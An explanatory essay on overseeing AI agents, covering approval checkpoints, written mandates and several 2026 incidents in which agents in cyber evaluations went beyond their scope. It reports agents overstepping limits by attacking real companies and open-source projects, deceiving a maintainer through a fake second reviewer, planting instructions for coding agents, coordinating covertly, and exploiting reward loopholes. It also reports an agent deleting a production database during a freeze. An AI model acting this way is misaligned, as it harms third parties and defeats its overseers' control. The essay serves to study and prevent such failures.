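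Pausing matters most before an irreversible action, because interrupting the agent once it has started may be too late. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds. Few people watching the screen would have understood what was happening in that time.

Such pauses might be rare. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of tool calls made through its public API appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 120 of the 15,000 requests would need approval each year, or about one every two working days. Spending ten minutes on each of those would take the manager 20 hours a year, slightly less than the nearly 21 hours needed to spend five seconds on every request. The comparison is rough because the 0.8% is Claude's own estimate and most of the calls had nothing to do with customer databases.

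A sandbox can remove many of the remaining prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that letting commands run automatically in a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Developers seem to want something similar, as 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

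Limiting checkpoints to irreversible actions requires somebody to work out first which actions are irreversible. Suppose the reduced set of checkpoints covers 12 of the year's 15 out-of-scope actions, and the manager, with more time for each, catches 90% of them. She stops 10.8 on average, compared with 7.5 if she reviewed everything and caught half. If the checkpoints cover only eight of the 15, she stops 7.2, which is no improvement unless the seven that run without review are easy to undo.

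Automatic classification is not yet good enough to settle this. In Yan's system, a model sorted tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete something. When a rule prohibited one kind of action, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. It also classified tools rather than individual calls, which is a serious limitation because whether an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances. A deleted customer entry can be restored while last night's backup exists, but perhaps not after the next backup replaces it.

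Asking users to set the rules didn't work well either. A third group in Yan's experiment first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope requests they were asked about. Their rate of blocking out-of-scope actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided on every action, even though they received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to set in for anyone.

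Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that the operator's policy define high-impact actions in advance and tie them to specific tools, so that the agent's model does not have to infer which actions are high-impact from the wording of a request. In a preliminary evaluation across 144 scenarios and seven model families, their approach blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised work ranged from 75 to 92%, so at the lower end the checks obstructed a good deal of it.

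No one person at the wholesaler is likely to know enough to write such a policy. The IT staff know when the backup runs, and the sales manager knows which customer would close an account over one mistaken email. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which leaves each operator to decide what counts as high stakes.

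## Unclear instructions about what an agent may do

The sales manager can judge an agent's request only if she knows what the agent is supposed to be doing. Often the only statement of this is an instruction she typed herself, such as "Clean up the customer list before Monday." That instruction leaves open whether the agent may remove inactive customers.

### What a usable mandate contains

A usable mandate specifies the goal, the systems in scope, the forbidden means, the people the work may affect, and when the agent must stop and ask. The manager could rewrite her instruction like this:

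| Part | What "clean up" leaves open | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which changes count as cleaning | Merge entries that describe the same customer, and put telephone numbers into one format. Keep every order history. |
| Systems in scope | Which copies of the data the agent may change | Change the customer table only. Everything not listed here is out of scope. |
| Forbidden means | Whether any tool that works is acceptable | Do not delete a customer who has no duplicate. Use no login except your own. |
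| People affected | Whether the agent may contact anyone | Send no messages to customers. Put questions to the sales manager. |
| When to stop and ask | What to do in doubtful cases | Ask if two entries have different tax numbers, or if you cannot finish within these limits. Wait for her answer. An unfinished list is acceptable. |

Instructions that only list the systems an agent may change do not protect the people connected with those systems, such as customers and colleagues. An agent might change only the customer table but still embarrass the company by emailing 300 customers to ask which of two addresses is current. Another might work towards the right goal in the right table but use a colleague's password to finish the job.

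An agent told to stop and ask still has incentives to proceed without the information or authority it needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call these incentives "compliance bias". In one of their examples, a user tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus without specifying which Sarah, how much or why. The agent should ask for those details, but many benchmarks score only whether it completes the task.

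Suppose the company employs two Sarahs, and the agent's guess has a probability *g* of being right. A benchmark that gives one point for a correct result and nothing otherwise rewards guessing whenever *g* is above zero, because asking may leave the task unfinished. If a wrong bonus instead costs *L* points and asking costs nothing, guessing has an expected value of

*g* − (1 − *g*)*L*.

This is positive only if *g* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should guess only when it is more than 91% sure. If the user could equally likely mean either of two Sarahs, the agent is only 50% sure and should ask. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an observation that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

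A detailed mandate takes time to write, and the manager will still overlook something. She can keep it short by stating a default for everything she has not listed and telling the agent that it may return an unfinished job.

### Silence, ambiguity, conflict and missing enforcement

Most possible actions are neither allowed nor forbidden by an agent's instructions, because nobody thought to mention them. An operator may assume that the agent will do only what is explicitly allowed, while the agent behaves as though it may do anything that isn't explicitly forbidden. Stating that any action not explicitly allowed is out of scope removes this difference, much as a firewall can block all traffic that its rules don't allow.

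An ambiguous instruction addresses the action, but its words have more than one reasonable meaning. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure described by Microsoft's AI red team, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole table. They also cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test with simulated tools, in which even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The users in that test meant no harm but left out details, and some agents made up the missing inputs. An agent that recognises such an ambiguity can resolve it by asking a short question.

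Instructions conflict when they both allow and forbid the same action. In the NanoGPT case, for example, one instruction limited the model to posting on Slack and another required a public pull request. The model needed to be told which instruction took precedence, because explaining each one more clearly would only have made the conflict more obvious.

An instruction can also depend on a false description of the agent's environment. The testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models, as Anthropic told its own, that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. According to OpenAI (2026), a model then exploited a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target. Prohibiting attacks on real websites might not have helped, since the model appeared to treat this one as part of the simulation.

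Finally, an instruction may be clear but have no mechanism to enforce it. For example, in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's later admission: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." The founder learned of the deletion only afterwards.

Better wording probably would not have prevented this. The agent could describe the freeze accurately afterwards, although a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it. If the founder or Replit had withdrawn the agent's permission to change the database during the freeze, the database would have rejected the command. An urgent repair would then have had to wait for somebody to restore the permission, but a freeze is largely meant to impose that kind of delay.

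### The UK AI Security Institute incident

On 25 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute began an evaluation that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or agents practise attacks. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, a piece of hidden data that proves success.

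AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out.

OpenAI reports that the agents' prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The institute meant the agents to stay inside the simulated network. A careful reader could have worked that out from the list of targets, but nobody had written it down.

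The most serious sequence of actions involved an agent running Claude Mythos 5. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent connected an open-source developer's email domain with one it had seen in its test environment. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of a target in that environment. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means compromising software that the intended victim uses. The agent created a GitHub account and submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a project called myNetwork.

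Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The agent altered the code, insisted it was harmless and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who agreed. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he told Reuters he had begun to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change for security reasons and closed the request.

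The agent also sent emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads, and hid instructions for coding agents in a report of a supposed bug. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from the institute's technical report which shows that the agent briefly gained access to the sandbox of an outsider who was testing its code. The institute found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and harm was only narrowly avoided.

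Two of the 19 out-of-scope actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, the agent reused a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. In the second, it exposed to the internet a server in its test environment that contained attack code. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

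On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The institute had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are not a reliable comparison of the models, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and the runs could affect each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so an action in one run could make actions in later runs more likely.

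AISI names several contributing factors besides the disabled classifiers:

- The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently.
- Some received a misconfigured prompt, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope.
- They had open internet access without purpose-built monitoring.
- Nobody had specifically told them not to use that access against outsiders or to avoid deceiving people.

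According to SC Media, agents on the harder range mistakenly received the misconfigured prompt, which belonged to the easier range. This mistake does not fully explain the incident, because AISI found that some agents with the correct prompt also went out of scope. Most of the other factors were present throughout, so the incident cannot show how much each contributed.

### Tasks that no model has solved

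Stronger evidence on task difficulty comes from OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one:

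(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The difference is large, but it does not isolate the effect of impossibility. An agent that solves its task has no further reason to look for help, while one that fails may use its entire budget of reasoning tokens. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of time. Some of the 198 tasks may also be possible but too hard for the models that have tried them. The benchmark's creators say that a fraction of the tasks may be impossible, but this does not establish which ones.

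A cleaner experiment would give agents two versions of each task, one solvable and one with the solution removed, with the same budget for each. The institute's misconfigured prompt accidentally produced a similar comparison, but on only one challenge, and the runs could influence one another.

Training can also teach an agent to keep going when its instructions and tools do not match. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site and make the post's update time exactly noon on a certain date. The interface offered no way to set the time, so the agent searched its environment, gained administrative access and changed the time through another program. It received a positive reward, which could make similar behaviour more likely. Whoever wrote the task presumably wanted to test whether the agent could use a website, but the reward depended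 on the displayed time.

Operators can tell an agent that it may return a job unfinished, which takes almost no effort and gives the agent an alternative to searching for a way around its limits. This will have less effect on a model whose training has consistently rewarded finishing, so developers also need to find training tasks that can't be solved as intended and stop rewarding workarounds. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that none remain.

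### The effect of production instructions

After the intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic system prompts it uses to evaluate research models with the system prompt and harness from one of its products. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request, and a harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. OpenAI preliminarily found that the product's system prompt and harness together could reduce compromises more than a hundredfold.

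If this result holds up, it is encouraging for anyone who writes mandates. OpenAI says the system prompts in Codex encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. But the experiment changed the prompt and the harness together, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from the prompt. A harness can affect which tools an agent has, how long it works and what it sees after an error. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to run each prompt with each harness, four sets of runs in all, with the same reasoning budget.

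OpenAI's report also describes the production set-up inconsistently, as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. It gives no absolute rates or number of runs for the comparison, and "can drop" may describe the best result instead of the average. If the baseline were 30%, for example, a hundredfold fall would still leave three compromises per 1,000 runs. That could be too many if agents shared a message board, since one agent's stolen credentials would then be available to all the others.

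The result does not show that production instructions would have prevented the July intrusion. The agents in that incident worked alongside many others and could draw on earlier agents' notes, so an evaluation that tests agents separately might miss the influence they had on one another.

### Simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

The institute later built simulations based on what its own agents had done. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results AISI published in September. With cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Other models simulated the results of every tool call, so no real developer received a message and no real project was at risk.

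The institute also tested how much a clearer instruction helps. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures from the system card, which OpenAI published with the model to describe its capabilities and risks. Astra pursued supply chain attacks in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the prompt did not address internet access, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when the prompt prohibited it. The 29.2% comes from the later publication and counts completed attacks, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

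This is better evidence about wording than OpenAI's hundredfold figure, because it compares a prompt that doesn't mention the behaviour with one that explicitly prohibits it. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two cases under the prohibition. The true rate under the prohibition could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 1.4%, which would make the reduction at least eightfold and possibly far greater.

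A complete ban on internet access is also easier to interpret than most real mandates. In July, the institute needed the agents to download tools from the internet without contacting strangers. The experiment does not show how well Astra would follow a rule that permits downloads but forbids such contact. In a separate variation, the institute specified that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

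Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified some of its attacks by claiming that they were not dangerous or not forbidden. The second justification treats any action that isn't explicitly forbidden as permitted. It is a poor excuse when the instructions already limit the scope, but it shows why an operator should state whether unlisted actions are permitted by default.

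Astra often stopped to ask permission, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. In a subset of runs that the institute chose as likely to produce violations, Astra tried to ask permission 81% of the time and went ahead after receiving only automated messages 27% of the time. According to Help Net Security, the automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

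The reply was itself an unclear instruction. A contractor who asked a client for permission and was told to use their best judgement might also go ahead, but probably wouldn't attack a stranger's software. An agent that works overnight will often get no answer or an automatic one, so its mandate should specify who can give permission and what to do until that person replies, which for a high-stakes action should be to wait.

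The main weakness of these simulations is that Astra often recognised that its surroundings might not be real. If it attacked because it believed nobody could be harmed, the attack rates are higher than they would be outside a test. However, Gooding notes the institute's warning that other models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. An agent that makes this mistake is more dangerous, even if it would not attack a target it knew was real.

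### Inferred limits and stated limits

One argument is that a well-trained agent should infer ordinary limits from the purpose of its task, because any list of forbidden actions will be incomplete. Someone hiring a security tester, for example, would not think to forbid inventing two people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malware. The institute had relied on a similar assumption. It explains that explicit instructions on internet use and deception had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers and users intend.

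There is some evidence that training can improve this kind of judgement. Astra asked for permission when its predecessors did not, and Gooding reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one test, compared with 0% for Astra. But the improvement evidently did not carry over to the institute's simulations, where Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

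Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the problem may be hard to fix. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to stop models from choosing unauthorised routes but still cannot do so. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations. The institute's definition of cheating covers both out-of-scope and explicitly prohibited actions, so the finding does not show how many attempts a clearer prompt would have prevented.

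Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes the hacking more to the people who set up the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Willison was also unsurprised by the attacks on real targets, because the agents had open internet access and the classifiers were disabled. The institute did create the opportunity, but that explains the hacking better than the choice of victim, because the agents had a list of networks to attack and the developer's project was not on it.

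The practical disagreement is over how far an operator can rely on an agent to infer its limits when the task is hard and the obvious methods have failed. The agents in these cases went furthest out of scope under those conditions, so inference alone is poor protection against irreversible harm. Operators still need it for the many minor choices they will never list. Stating the important limits helps, judging by the institute's figures of 12% and 0.4%, and takes little effort. Where a breach would be serious, the operator should also enforce the limit.

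The wholesaler's IT staff can enforce "change the customer table only" with a database permission, but no permission corresponds exactly to "do not deceive anyone". Blocking outgoing messages would stop the agent from deceiving customers by email, but also from sending them anything useful. For limits they cannot express as permissions, the staff have to rely on training, the wording of the mandate and someone monitoring the agent. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the lack of monitoring the common failure in the summer's test incidents.

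The institute has adopted parts of each approach. It now requires staff to actively justify internet access, and it announced finer network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable as intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute later ran its most difficult range with the internet off. A misconfiguration still gave the models more access to the simulated network's internal systems than the researchers intended.

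## Divided responsibility and warnings nobody acts on

Even with a clear mandate and a strong sandbox, people must still test the sandbox, answer its alarms and stop the agent if it goes out of scope. During 2026, several AI developers discovered gaps in how this work was done. Sometimes two companies failed to check something that either could have checked. In other cases, employees saw a warning but had no clear duty to pass it on, or no clear authority to act on it.

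### Five decisions to assign

Suppose the wholesaler pays a contractor to host its agent. The two companies have to settle five questions, and they can leave any of them unanswered without noticing.

| Question | How it can go unanswered |
|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary? | The sales manager describes the task and the contractor chooses the permissions, but nobody compares the two. |
| Who verifies it? | The IT staff and the contractor each assume that the other has tested the sandbox. |
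| Who receives alarms? | Warnings go to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. |
| Who can stop the agent? | The contractor's engineer sees the problem but believes that only the manager may end the job. |
| Who tells affected parties? | The contractor wants to finish its investigation first, and the wholesaler does not know that anything has happened. |

Software companies usually assign responsibility for failures by component and by severity. The team that owns a program is responsible for its faults, and the most visible failures go to the most senior people. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that agents disrupt both practices. Responsibility for one harmful action could lie with the model, the person who wrote the prompt, the owner of a tool or the manager who approved the work. An agent that successfully completes an out-of-scope action may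 also cause no error for a conventional alarm to detect.

Iyer recommends naming an owner for each connection between teams as well as for each component, because the worst failures in the analysis occurred at those connections. This result comes from a model of team structures, not from observing real teams. It also assumes that teams working with agents lack owners for these connections. The incidents of 2026 support that assumption, at least for AI developers. Companies also cannot assign responsibility to the agent itself. Iyer cites a 2024 ruling that held Air Canada liable for a refund policy its chatbot had invented, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

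### The open connection in Irregular's tests

Irregular builds cyber evaluations and runs them for several AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got out of Irregular's exercises and into the systems of three real organisations. The models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

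Anthropic wrote the prompt, but the exercise ran in Irregular's environment, so the prompt stated as fact something that only the environment's configuration could make true. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July, although the earliest incident it later found dates from January. Trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment would probably have revealed the fault in a minute. Anthropic accepts that either company could have validated the connections beforehand or examined the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

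Sharing a check between two companies can make it less reliable. Suppose a company that knows it is solely responsible would test 90% of its environments. If two companies share the job, each may expect the other to be thorough and test only half. If they choose which environments to test independently, they will leave a quarter untested on average, instead of 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why it may be better to name one company as the tester.

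From early April, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had strengthened its own systems, but in tests built by a partner it relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

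The three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Four of those runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The model struggled to reach its fictional target, then found a real company with a matching domain name. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry for the fictional company to install. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In the sixth run, an internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application.

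### How the models responded to real targets

All three models saw evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic later reran the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence, to see whether they would act differently.

| Model | Response in the incident | Response in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | Attacked significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
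| Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, decided that it was in a simulation and continued | Kept attacking when the signs became clearer, but stopped when they were unambiguous |
| Internal research model | First took the internet for a replica, then recognised the target as real and stopped | Kept attacking in most reruns |

Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then treated the 2026 date on the systems, which was correct, as evidence that somebody had staged them. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context.

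In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also regretted relying so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. The revised account is more convincing because the reruns tested those statements. Still, Anthropic thinks the incidents wouldn't have occurred without the open connection.

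In July, Anthropic noted that only the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped, which looked like progress. Its behaviour in the reruns suggests that this was partly luck. In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. If an agent tries to stop but can neither end its run nor reach a person, the operator has wasted one of its better warnings that something is wrong.

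Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. It wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about what the environment allows. These practices make the evaluator responsible for verification, but Anthropic will still need to check that the evaluator has done it, or the two companies could repeat the original mistake despite the new practices.

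### The same fault at Meta and Google

Irregular's other customers had similar incidents. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach and, according to CTV News, attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic, by contrast, said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That approach is more useful because the developer decides whether to supply a model without the usual safeguards and can refuse until somebody has tested the environment.

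Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and used credentials from public repositories to enter the other two. Google says Gemini stopped each time once it identified the companies as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended.

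If Google's account is right, Gemini behaved better than most of the Claude models, but its decisions to stop in May protected only the companies it had already reached. Anthropic says Irregular did not know about the open connection until July, so those decisions evidently did not lead to a repair. Each developer could see only its own runs, and only Irregular could have noticed that several customers had the same problem. Irregular told the affected developers in late July and says it has since fixed all known issues.

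### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI ran the environment from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, so warnings didn't have to go through another company to reach the people who could stop the agents. The first warning came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board in the package service and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI reports no decision that followed from this observation. The team apparently had no established way to report it to somebody with authority over the whole research environment.

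On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to post messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain this advice or name anyone who made the final decision.

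Agents in a cyber evaluation are supposed to attack things, so a scan is less surprising there than on an office network. The staff needed a rule that distinguished attacks on the assigned target from attacks on the systems hosting the test. They also missed that agents had become administrators of the package service the previous evening. Stopping the run could have made a difference, because the first confirmed case of agents running their own commands there came on 29 June, two days after the alert.

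On 5 July, after the outage, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control, and they took the service offline that day. The outage brought a stronger response than the more informative alert eight days earlier. This fits Iyer's description of teams that escalate problems according to how severe they look.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, so OpenAI's repairs addressed the package service but not the agents' cooperation. In August, OpenAI's researchers said that the agents had used the board before the breach without the company's knowledge (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's later report shows that two groups of employees had seen the board. Both accounts can be true only if "the company" means its leaders.

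Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not name anyone who approved the restart or describe any test that the rebuilt service had to pass first. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight. Someone responsible for the restart decision needed to ask whether the agents would find another flaw, because the people repairing the service had a narrower job.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody had yet connected the breach with OpenAI's agents.

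On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and took control of a machine outside their container. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation entirely and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

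Even then, OpenAI had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. It reported that all work with the affected model family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running on 29 July. To stop an agent completely, an organisation needs a full list of where it is running as well as the authority to shut it down.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

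### Normalisation of deviance or a missing category

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, so shuttle flights continued, and each safe return made the damage look more normal. In Vaughan's account, people followed the organisation's procedures while their standard for acceptable risk gradually loosened.

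Parts of the OpenAI sequence resemble this. Employees saw the message board in May and again in June, and agents kept working both times. The responders on 27 June understood what the agents were doing and still advised letting the run continue. After the compromise in July, OpenAI resumed testing within two days.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. NASA's standard shifted over several years and many flights, whereas OpenAI's warnings covered about six weeks. Vaughan's explanation also requires a group that sees the same anomaly repeatedly and becomes used to it. OpenAI gives no indication that the responders in June knew what the other team had seen in May, and the leaders in July could hardly have become used to the board, because they did not know about it.

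OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A research team might treat an agent that leaves notes for other agents as a training problem. A security team looking for an intruder might find an authorised evaluation instead and relax. This explains the advice on 27 June well, without assuming that anyone's standards gradually changed.

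The missing category does not explain everything. Internet access from a supposedly isolated environment and an unauthorised administrator account are both ordinary security violations, whatever caused them. The missing category also cannot explain why nobody stopped the agents in May or why testing resumed so quickly in July. The explanation is convenient for OpenAI, because people forgive a failure more easily when the problem is new.

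Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy, from the same study, may fit better. It describes how an organisation's divisions keep people from seeing the full significance of information, even when nobody hides it. One OpenAI team knew about the board in May, the responders knew in June, and the leaders deciding what to do in July did not know. The on-call notes from 27 June would help test these explanations. They would favour normalisation if the staff cited earlier incidents as a reason not to worry, and a missing category if the staff wondered which team should handle the problem.

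### Decision rights and the 30-minute pause

In an August report, OpenAI said it would add a protocol for misaligned agents to its incident response plan. The protocol is to define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must take part. It is also to establish who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. These are sensible choices because the earlier warnings had exposed most of the same gaps, but the report does not say who will make these decisions.

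OpenAI's monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody had established a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the work unless somebody can establish that nothing is wrong. This makes sense when a pause costs much less than an intrusion. If a pause costs $20,000 in lost computing time and would prevent a $2 million loss if the alert is real, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real alert exceeds 1%. Frequent false alarms would raise the total cost, and staff might then start dismissing alerts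 too readily.

If the alarm on 19 July had paged responders immediately and they had paused the evaluation after half an hour under the rule, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. It is less clear whether the rule would have helped on 27 June. The responders confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule should have led to a pause, but only if OpenAI had classed a network scan as a severe alert. They might also have called the alert a false positive because the scan came from an authorised evaluation rather than an intruder. OpenAI should define a false positive as an alert where no out-of-scope action occurred, regardless of who started the run.

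The rule also does not cover disagreements among the three teams. The research team may want the results of a run, while the security team may be the first to see the danger. If any one team could pause a run, and all three had to agree before it restarted, the agent would not keep working while they argued. This would cause some unnecessary delays, but they are easier to accept than the sequence of events in early July.

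Half an hour is also too long for some actions, such as the nine-second deletion of a production database and its backups. To prevent damage that fast, the operator has to block the action beforehand or rely on an automatic stop. OpenAI says it is building an automatic stop for cases where nobody answers a page. Automatic stops can also fail, as OpenAI's did on 20 September. If the monitoring alert that day counted as severe, staff should have paused the run long before it ended.

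### The Medicare portal and the delayed notification

An organisation can stop an agent and still fail the people the agent affected. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had denied the agent some of the information it was looking for. The agent obtained non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

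The delays were more serious than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs them from emails and text messages released to parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
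| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have been told | 92 |

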